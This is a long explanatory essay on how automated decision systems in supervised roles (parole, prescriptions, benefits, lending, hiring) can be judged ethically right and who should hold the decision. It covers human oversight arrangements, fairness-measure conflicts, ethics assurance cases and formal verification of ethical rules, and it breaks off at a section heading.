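# Ethically right decisions by AI in jobs that need human supervision, and who should hold the decision

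## Supervised jobs, AI decisions and the three questions they raise

Automated decision systems are software that scores people, recommends what to do about them or settles their cases outright. Some apply rules written by a programmer, and others apply patterns learned from past cases. Employers, lenders, welfare agencies, prisons and hospitals use them for work that used to rest on a person's judgement, such as sifting job applications, granting credit, stopping a benefit or renewing a prescription. Philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and psychologists have written about whether these decisions are ethically acceptable and who should make them. Much of the difficulty comes from jobs that already had a supervisor, because the software may take over the work, its supervision or some of both.

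### What a supervisor does

A decision role is the position of the person or system whose judgement settles a case and from whom others can demand a justification. Magistrates who set bail and loan officers both hold decision roles. Software can clearly settle a case, but it is much less clear whether it can justify its judgement, and several of the arguments about who should decide depend on whether it can.

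A supervisor checks the work, corrects it when it is wrong, authorises steps that nobody should take alone, and answers for the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as deliberately monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm, a job that an organisation has to assign to someone. They distinguish doing a task from overseeing it, using the example of an AI tool that marks possible bleeding in head scans and gives a probability. The radiologist who reads the marked scan and makes the diagnosis is doing the task with the tool's help. The senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance are providing oversight. The distinction is not sharp, since a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient also counts as an overseer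 under the paper's definition. Still, a hospital where doctors read every scan but nobody studies the pattern of errors has only part of the oversight the paper describes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea that a person should authorise a machine's consequential actions to debates about autonomous weapons, and the idea that a person should catch its mistakes before they cause harm to aviation. A third idea is that a person should answer for the result. Ali Shah, who advises companies on AI at the consultancy Accenture, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people who apply for a loan want somebody accountable to have helped make the decision. They may well still want this after learning that the software is more accurate than the loan officer.

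### From advice to decision

Software can take over more of a decision without the software itself changing. Louisiana officials and university researchers developed a risk score called TIGER about a decade ago to work out what classes or counselling a prisoner needed. From 2018, the parole board also used the score as one factor among several. Under a law that took effect in August 2024, only prisoners with a low-risk score can have a parole hearing, so the board can no longer disagree with a higher score and release the prisoner. Seven experts told ProPublica, which reported the story with Verite News, that no other American state does this. Alonzo Allen had a moderate score at his hearing in 2021, where a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, who had the same score and a similar criminal history, received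 a letter cancelling his 2024 hearing two months before it was due.

Utah is handing the decision to renew some prescriptions over to AI in planned stages. In a pilot programme, an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review the decisions afterwards, according to the pharmacy-benefits firm Healthesystems.

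Until April 2022, Australian officials had to reduce or cancel a job seeker's income support if the person had persistently missed obligations, such as appointments, without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that month let officials choose whether to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically, without anyone considering the job seeker's circumstances. Information Age reported from the same investigation that officials had not used their new discretion.

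It can be hard to tell where a credit decision is made, because one firm calculates the score and another refuses the loan. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

Hiring has a similar problem. Workday, which sells personnel software, advises that AI may screen candidates but not reject them on its own. This is harder than it sounds, because if software ranks five hundred applicants and a recruiter reads only the top twenty, the other 480 are out of the running without anyone having rejected them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its example is a tool that police in Durham,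 England, adopted in 2017 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were running alone when people rely that heavily on its recommendations.

### In, on and over the loop

These arrangements are usually described by where a person stands in relation to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each decision. Someone on the loop watches the system run and steps in on exceptions, while someone over the loop sets its aims and checks overall results. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines use the term "human in command" for a role similar to "over the loop". The legal newsletter In Principle, in *Human oversight of AI systems*, illustrates this role with a system that sets pay rises, where a person checks that the overall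 pattern stays within a defined level of parity but doesn't examine each employee's rise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that involve sums above a certain value or vulnerable people.

Baum and Laux offer a sharper test, which is whether a decision would still come out if the person were removed. If not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop, even if their sign-off is routine. If a decision would still come out, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, a computer that acts if a human approves is one step away from a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, because if the human doesn't respond, the first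 computer doesn't act and the second does.

By this test, the physicians in Utah are in the loop for the first 250 patients, because no renewal goes to the pharmacy without their review. For the next 1,000, the renewal has already happened, so a reviewer can only change how later cases go. Baum and Laux still class delayed review as being on the loop, along with limits that a person sets in advance and can revise, though both arrangements are close to what other writers call "over". Whether someone is in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Louisiana's parole board remains in the loop for prisoners with low scores, who cannot get parole without its vote, but it has no place in the process for prisoners with moderate or high scores.

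These terms describe a person's position but not what the person does there. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "human in the loop" has become a way to suggest safety, much as "greenwashing" suggests environmental virtue, and that the metaphor hides what happens in a particular decision. Their criticism has merit, because a clerk who approves every recommendation unread, perhaps out of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), still counts as being in the loop. Baum and Laux would not call that clerk an overseer, and doubt that the clerk would meet the EU's legal duty of effective oversight.

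### Three separate questions

Describing who approves what does not show that the decisions are good. Three questions remain, which people often treat as one: what makes a decision ethically right, how anyone could know that a system decides rightly, and who should hold the decision role.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) separates working out what a machine ought to do, which it assigns to moral philosophy together with the law, from making sure that the machine does it. Early results from Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah illustrate the difference. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the physicians were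 Doctronic's own. Even if the 91% figure is sound, its value as evidence depends on what counts as a right renewal. If a right renewal is one that a competent physician would sign, the figure is real evidence, though about one recommended renewal in eleven remains to be explained. If it is one that leaves the patient better off a year later, the figure is much weaker evidence. Interpreting a test result requires a standard, and once people agree on one, they still need a way to test whether the machine meets it.

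Who should decide is a question of authority. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that power over people must serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and be exercised by those with the authority to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use this scheme but concentrate on authority, which they think writers on automated decisions have neglected in favour of fairness, accuracy and efficiency. Their main argument is an analogy in which an investor with an excellent record would manage the money of a friend who spends impulsively and takes big risks better than the friend does, but has no right to manage it.

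Some philosophers reject this and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on. On their view, answering the other two questions also settles who should decide, because the role should go to whichever decider is best and has been shown to be best. The two sides disagree about whether a person still has a complaint when an unauthorised decider gets their case right. Stone and Mittelstadt think so, though they allow that other considerations can outweigh the complaint. Apartheid South Africa had an illegitimate government, for example, but preventing murder was still reason enough for it to enforce the law against murder. By the same reasoning, it might be acceptable, all things considered, for someone with no authority to run a very accurate system, even though the objection to that person running it would remain.

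*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for public agencies, which also owe people reasons, participation and review.

In actual cases, whether a decision is right and who should make it are separate questions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built the Bluetooth protocol that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on their phones. They chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. Even if they did, the choice belonged to public health authorities. Similarly, Australia's system made 985 unlawful benefit cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). An official who weighed those people's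 circumstances might have cancelled some of the payments anyway, but the system's cancellations were still unlawful because the decision was an official's to make.

Someone with the right to make a decision can still make the wrong one. The friend in the analogy has every right to buy a bad share, and may lose everything on it. Louisiana's legislators have the authority to write parole rules, although several legal scholars doubt that they may apply this one to people already in prison. The score they chose is based on factors such as age at first arrest and past parole violations, and not on anything a prisoner has done in prison to reform. People can still object that this is unfair to someone like Alexander, even though the legislators voted for it. Allen's nearly four years without a parole violation since release do not show that the board judges better than the score, because that would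 require knowing how everyone else the board released has fared.

### An invented case: the warehouse dismissal

In this invented case, a warehouse's productivity system counts the items each worker picks per hour and compares the count with a target. One worker falls far below the target for several weeks while ill. The system has no record of the illness and recommends dismissal.

Every entry in the worker's file is true and the arithmetic is correct. Whether dismissal would be right depends on whether output lost to illness should count against a worker, which a more exact count of items would not settle. Even if the company agrees that it should not count, someone still has to find out how the system handles cases where relevant facts are missing from its data. Checking its calculations against that same data will not reveal the problem. The EDPS suggests that a benefits system should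 alert a person when a case does not fit its criteria, for instance when income records conflict with declared income. In the warehouse, no records conflict. A sudden drop in a steady worker's output could serve as a warning, but only if a designer had built the system to treat it as one.

Another question is whose decision it is. The site manager might have to sign the dismissal, have two days to stop it, or see only monthly totals. The employer probably has the authority to dismiss, since Stone and Mittelstadt treat powers the law already grants, including hiring and firing, as needing no new justification. The software company that set the target has a weaker claim to authority, because its choice of threshold helps determine who loses a job and nobody gave it that power over the workers. Stone and Mittelstadt raise the same worry about Northpointe, whose risk score American judges use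 in deciding whom to detain before trial.

If the worker had also been stealing stock, dismissal might be the right outcome, but the system would have reached it without any information about the theft. A manager who knows about the illness and still approves the dismissal makes a bad decision, even though the manager is the right person to make it.

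## Stating what counts as an ethically acceptable decision

The warehouse case illustrates that testing cannot show that a decision is right until someone has said what counts as right. Engineers define verification as establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements. Without a requirement, a tester can describe what the system does but has nothing to compare it with. Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* why ethical requirements are hard to state. Ideally one would prove that a machine always does the right thing, but people often disagree about what that is. For instance, they disagree about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and small changes in the story alter their answers.

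### Where a standard can come from

One way to state what counts as acceptable is to write an ethical theory into the system as rules. In machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into computers, this is the "top-down" approach. Many such systems contain a fixed list of axioms, such as "do not lie", that the machine cannot evaluate. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) tries to replace the list with a formal version of Kant's universal law test, which checks whether everyone could act on the same principle and forbids no particular act in advance. People can read rules and check them with established methods for verifying programs. But no ethical theory is widely accepted, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out, and rules can conflict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine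 moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people.

The AI system Delphi is "bottom-up", meaning that it learns from examples. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi classes killing a bear to save a child as okay and killing one to please a child as wrong. It matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of examples it had not seen before, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

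The 92.8% measures agreement with one group of people. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) examine an earlier version of Delphi and argue that a population's average judgement is no substitute for a system of ethics, which people form and revise through debate. They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes people's views, because an answer of "it's wrong" is already a prescription. A lender that trains a model on its loan officers' past approvals likewise adopts their standard, including their prejudices, and may never write that standard down.

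Hybrid systems combine the two approaches. For example, a machine might learn how good or bad various outcomes are and then apply a theory to those values. Jiang and colleagues favour a hybrid based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their judgements about cases and their general principles in light of each other. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) grants that mixing the approaches may be a good way to teach a machine but denies that it amounts to ethical reasoning. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the criticism that hybrids without an explicit theory are both rigid and opaque. For anyone who has to check the system, it matters more whether what the machine learns ends up as rules that a person can read, because the methods for checking top-down systems then work on it too, as Dennis and Fisher note.

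Professional codes are a more familiar source. Doctors have the Hippocratic Oath, and pilots have the rules of the air, which Dennis, Fisher and others built into the reasoning of an uncrewed aircraft alongside some ethical principles. One advantage of these codes is that practitioners already answer to them. But they are meant for trained people, who can notice when a rule does not fit the case.

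A standard can also come from a fair procedure, so that people who disagree about ethics accept it because of how they reached it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses aligning AI with fairly and impartially negotiated standards. It adds that this requires a society in which people can agree freely, which engineers cannot supply. Actual negotiation is also slow and takes a lot of effort. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, therefore propose that AI systems approximate what the parties would agree to, using shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. The people bound by such an agreement would never have taken part in it, so someone would still have to check that the approximation was good.

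### Why sign-off is not enough

Dennis and Fisher think there is still something to check after the people affected have stated their values and approved the way a system represents them. Their reason comes from developing a smart home that reasons by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad effects. Roughly, such an action is permissible if the good outweighs the bad, whoever acts intends some good and nothing bad, and the bad effect is not the means to the good one.

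In one example, a fire breaks out at night in a home that can turn on the lights and try to evacuate people, who can leave only if they can see. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. Since the total was +9, they expected the home to turn on the lights and get everyone out. The home did not evacuate them. The doctrine forbade it because having the lights on counted as a bad effect and was also the means by which people could leave.

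A resident might happily approve every value in that model and the doctrine too. The problem appears only when someone works out what they imply together. The system's developers had not done this, and when they wrote the original paper they could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on, so that having the lights on is no longer bad in itself.

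Even where a dilemma has no agreed answer, they think developers can require a system to apply its chosen ethical theory correctly. With colleagues, they programmed a robot to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put avoiding harm to people first, obeying orders second and self-protection third. Using model checking, which searches every possible run of a model, they showed that the robot chose an option that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. This is good evidence that the program applies the laws correctly, but it does not support the laws themselves, which they used as a test case despite the laws' obvious shortcomings.

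The system should also give the right answer in scenarios where people agree. People can agree, without solving the trolley problem, that a house should be evacuated in a fire, day or night, and that an aircraft making an emergency landing should use a public road only if no empty field is available. In the warehouse, managers and unions who disagree about productivity targets could still agree that the system must never recommend dismissing someone solely for output lost to illness. But such requirements cover only the situations someone anticipated.

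### When fairness measures conflict

For systems that score people, the standard is often a number, such as how often the system wrongly flags members of each group. Reasonable measures of this kind can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score for defendants. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe answered that among defendants with a high-risk rating, the same proportion of each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. If two groups reoffend at different rates, the equality that Northpointe defended makes some inequality in error rates unavoidable. Within each group, four quantities obey this equation:

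FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p, the base rate, is the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the proportion of reoffenders who have a high-risk rating.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of non-reoffenders who have a high-risk rating.

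Suppose that TPR and PPV are both 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score rates 400 of them high-risk. A PPV of 0.8 means that one high-risk rating in five is wrong, so another 100 people are rated high-risk but do not reoffend. They are 20% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, 200 people reoffend and the score rates 160 of them high-risk, along with 40 of the 800 non-reoffenders, or 5%. The false positive rate is four times as high in the first group, even though the score identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups and a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct.

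Lowering the 20% false positive rate to 5% would mean giving up another equality. If PPV stayed at 0.8, the score would flag only 20% of reoffenders in that group instead of 80%. If TPR stayed at 0.8, a high-risk rating would have to be correct about 94% of the time in that group, compared with 80% in the other. Apart from trivial cases, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never flags anyone wrongly. In the Florida data on COMPAS, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

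Amsterdam had to choose between measures like these when it built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the whole group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
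| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | Of the people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who warrant no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. The city decided to equalise the false positive share because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It reweighted the training data, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in testing. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. When the city tried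 the new model on real applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The city shelved the pilot that November.

Chouldechova's equation shows that these measures cannot all be equal at once, but not that narrowing one gap always widens another. A more accurate model might narrow several. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. The equation also takes the base rate as given. Amsterdam's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, but caseworkers had decided who warranted it, and the city admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation.

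Statistics can show the drawbacks of each measure, but choosing one means deciding whose complaint matters most. An honest applicant has most reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that someone who has done nothing wrong will be investigated. An applicant who has already been flagged has more reason to care whether flags are equally reliable for everyone. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that organisations should first settle on a conception of fairness and derive the measure from it. They can then justify their choice, for example by saying that the measure tracks the mistakes that harm applicants most.

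Some conceptions of fairness reduce the decision-maker's benefit much more than others. In a lending example with German credit data, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) found that policies with separate rules for each group could do well by a Rawlsian conception of fairness, which looks to the worst-off, and keep about 98% of the lender's maximum benefit. Full equality between groups brought the benefit below 75%. The way rates are compared can also matter. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that possible discrimination may show up in the ratio of two rates but not in their difference. For instance, error rates of 2% and 0.5% are only 1.5 percentage points apart, but one is four times the other.

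### Who sets the threshold

In practice, the choice often falls to people whose main concern is not fairness. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists in American lending, where firms have tested their models for discrimination for decades. When a model produces a large disparity, many firms look for an alternative that performs about as well with less disparity. Somebody has to decide how much performance to give up, and according to the interviewees, firms nearly always set that threshold ad hoc.

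The business side makes the final decision. An executive may decide that the fairer model is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of using the original. Some modellers would accept no loss of performance. One interviewee thought this inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. Most interviewees blamed the variation partly on the lack of a clear threshold from regulators, and some were eager for a numerical one. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has instead removed liability for unjustified disparities from its main fair lending regulation, although courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits them.

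People outside these firms might well choose differently. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose measures and thresholds for the system features they cared about. Only six used the same measure for every feature, as AI experts often do.

### The ethics assurance case

Fairness between groups is only part of what makes a decision acceptable. An ethics assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is ethically acceptable overall for one defined use. The method comes from safety engineering. Britain's offshore industry, for example, adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template. Its top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose in a stated setting will be ethically acceptable,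 meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

The template rests on four principles best known from medical ethics, which Porter and colleagues illustrate with an imagined robo-taxi service. Under beneficence, the developers list who benefits and how. For each benefit, they have to show what kind it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to the people concerned, and that someone will keep monitoring it. Their evidence might include air quality measurements and consultations with passengers. Under non-maleficence, the avoidance of unjustified harm, they do the same for hazards, including injuries, lost privacy and lost jobs.

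Respect for autonomy can be divided into four claims: the system does not manipulate or deceive people, it responds to considerations they would endorse, they can give or refuse informed consent, and they can stop or avoid it if it malfunctions. Interviews with passengers and residents could help support these claims, as could evidence that people have the time and skill to intervene.

Justice, which takes priority, concerns how benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are distributed among the different groups. No group may bear only risks, and people who bear risks for very little benefit must receive compensation. The robo-taxi service must not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being useless to disabled passengers. Specialists and representatives of the people affected then use reflective equilibrium to work through the remaining trade-offs, until everyone can endorse the result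 without an unpalatable compromise. They might accept the robo-taxis on condition that human taxi drivers get retraining. A fifth, supporting principle, transparency, requires enough information for others to check the whole argument.

Applying the template to the warehouse could have exposed the problem with the dismissal system, because workers who fall ill risk dismissal and get little in return. But someone would have had to list those workers as a separate group, because a case that listed only "staff" might have missed them.

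Porter and colleagues insist that the template is not a checklist and that nobody should automate it. People still have to judge which limits on autonomy are undue, how much risk is tolerable and who counts as affected, perhaps including miners of raw materials or future generations. Psychological harm and loss of privacy have no settled measure. Powerful parties could also dominate the final discussion, so the paper recommends including someone independent, such as an ethicist. Critics of ethical principles for AI call them vague and unenforceable. The template partly answers the first criticism, because it makes developers spell out their claims, but it cannot stop a company from writing a persuasive case for a bad system. Later work includes *Fair by design* (2024), which applies the method to the fairness of clinical decision-support software, and *E-LENS* (2025), which builds the case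 from users' requirements.

### Evidence beyond accuracy in public services

An assurance case is only as good as its evidence, and an overall accuracy figure can hide a lot. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, November 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. The study used eight versions of the set-up, which differed in ways that an organisation might reasonably choose, such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning first.

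The versions' accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but they disagreed on 24.3% of the questions. For an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis, five versions chose the label "Law and Crime" and three chose "Social Welfare". If the labels had been decisions on benefit claims, about one claimant in four could have had a different result under another, similarly accurate set-up.

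Agreement between versions did not guarantee that a label was correct. For 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one, though Yorke does not assume that the humans were right. Leaving out every question on which the versions disagreed raised the default version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. An organisation could therefore improve its reported accuracy just by excluding the hard cases.

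Yorke also tried a rule that would send an output to a human reviewer if its confidence score fell below 0.99. The rule flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version. The lowest figure may be partly an artefact, because the score may not reflect confidence in the final label when the model reasons before answering.

For public services, Yorke recommends checking whether outputs stay stable across repeated runs and reasonable set-ups, whether they are correct against a reference, and whether the conclusions people draw from them hold up. In this experiment the broad conclusions held up, since the same five topics were the most common under every version, although the top two swapped places under three of them. The experiment covers one task and one ageing model, with no actual reviewers or decisions about people. On average, 2.78% of questions got a different label when the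 same set-up was run again. Yorke did those repeat runs about five months after the main experiment, so some of the variation between versions may reflect changes to the model in between.

Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance and found that they call for testing but leave important choices about measures and pass marks to suppliers and public bodies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds that the providers themselves set in advance. A British testing framework for the public sector gives an illustrative pass mark, which is that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable.

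## Proving that a system follows an ethical rule

Testing covers only some of the situations a system may meet, so a thousand successful tests do not rule out a violation in the next case. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property in every possible run. It suits rules that allow no exceptions, such as the proposed warehouse rule against dismissing workers solely for output lost to illness.

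Model checking is the most popular kind of formal verification, according to Charisi and colleagues. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. For a lift, a state might consist of the floor, whether the doors are open and whether the car is moving. The engineer then writes a property, such as "the doors are never open while the car is moving", in a temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". The checker works through every state that the lift can reach and either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. The main difficulty is that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, so that thirty yes/no switches have more than a billion possible settings.

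Theorem proving, another kind of formal verification, builds a mathematical argument step by step and can cover infinitely many states. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes it as powerful but harder to learn. Luckcuck also describes how researchers used model checking to verify the program that makes a pilotless aircraft's decisions against the British rules of the air for human pilots, a process that resembles licensing a professional.

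### The consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield and two colleagues built a small robot with a "consequence engine", a component that examines the robot's options before it acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a rewritten version of the engine that a model checker could handle.

The robot is heading for a target when a person walks towards a hole. It normally avoids collisions, but bumping into someone is better than letting them fall. The engine simulates every available action and predicts what will happen to each party. It scores each outcome 0 if the party is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. The human's safety comes first, so the engine adds up the human's scores under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same for the robot with the remaining actions. If several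 actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its target.

Suppose that the robot has four options:

| Action | Human's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to the target | 10 (falls) | 0 |
| Wait | 10 (falls) | 0 |
| Block the human from the near side | 4 (collision) | 4 (collision) |
| Block the human from the edge of the hole | 4 (collision) | 14 (collision, then falls) |

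When the human's safety ranks first, the engine rules out driving on and waiting, because their score of 10 is worse than the 4 for blocking. It then compares the two ways of blocking by the robot's own safety and chooses the near side.

Adding the two parties' scores would sometimes give a different answer. If the robot could reach the human only from the edge of the hole, blocking would score 18 in total and driving on would score 10, so a robot that minimised the total would let the human fall. A robot using the filter would still save the human, because no benefit to the robot can make up for a worse outcome for the human.

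Winfield's team had already tried the idea on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks playing the humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. With two in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in about 42%. Noise and small differences in who moved first affected the result. In *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) describes a run in which the robot dithered and rescued neither, and says he is not claiming that the robot is ethical in a formal sense.

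The e-puck robots scored each action with a weighted sum of things like danger to the humans and distance to the target, and took the action with the highest sum. Dennis and colleagues later verified a rewritten version of this program. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the rewrite replaced these measurements with logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and who suffers it. The proofs therefore apply to the rewritten program, not to the one that produced the rescue rates.

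### What the model checker proved

A physical room has too many possible states for a model checker, so Dennis and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because that is false in the model: in some runs the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in before reaching them. Dennis and colleagues then proved a narrower property for both humans, that a human never falls if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

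Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that human 1 never falls but human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. The proof still holds because in those runs the robot has no safe path to human 2. The robot's own first move causes this. Nobody is in danger yet, so the engine has no ethical reason to prefer one safe square to another, and the robot goes to the far corner because that corner is closest to the target. The hole then blocks its way to human 2. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot avoid a move that is harmless at the time but leaves only bad options later.

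Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which might or might not lead to a human falling, a robot falling, a human colliding or a robot colliding. The checker covered all 65,536 combinations. Whenever the engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole, every other action would have done so too. This is the stronger result because it does not depend on a grid's layout. It shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to the predictions it receives, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

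### Obligations over time

Other researchers have tried to check decisions about people against a list of duties. Deontic logic is a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Combined with temporal logic, it can express duties that last or that fall due later. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, write the right to appeal against a refused loan roughly like this:

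□(¬approved → ◇P(appeal))

The box means "always", the diamond means "eventually", and P means "it is permitted that". The formula means that whenever the system has not approved an application, the applicant may eventually appeal.

Priya and Rao wrote five properties for COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, and five for a loan system. They used Z3, an automated solver, to check them against example datasets. COMPAS failed three, which concerned assessing people without using sensitive attributes, labelling people as reoffenders because of their race, and labelling people with no prior offences as reoffenders. The loan system failed two, which required it to treat similar applicants alike and not to base decisions on gender. Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical.

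I'll-founded confidence is easy here, because the word "proved" covers a lot of modelling choices.

Priya and Rao acknowledge that the solver used only recorded facts and decisions, not the software behind the decisions. A record that a black defendant had a high score cannot show whether race affected the score.

Some of the formulas also give results that don't depend on how the system behaves. The race property forbids the conditional "if this person is African-American, the system labels them a reoffender". In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true of every white defendant. The property therefore fails if the records include even one white defendant. The appeal property holds by definition, because the encoding treats a loan applicant as able to appeal exactly when the lender has refused the application. Another property requires the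 system either to approve or not to approve each application, which is true even of a system that never replies.

The property about similar applicants is more useful, because a failure identifies two applicants with similar incomes and credit scores who got different results, and someone can ask the lender why. But a lender with a strict cut-off will often have such pairs, with one applicant just above the cut-off and the other just below.

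Priya and Rao also chose the properties themselves. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which concerns research that uses financial data to study mental health, instead takes its rules from an ethics review, a data protection assessment, earlier literature and the EU's AI Act.

Some researchers check a model of the decision-maker instead of its records. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then run a model checker on the result. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, work with agents that learn by trial and error. One of their algorithms checks whether an agent has the right obligations, and another changes the agent's policy to meet them.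 They demonstrated both algorithms on toy grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' policies.

### Formal Raising

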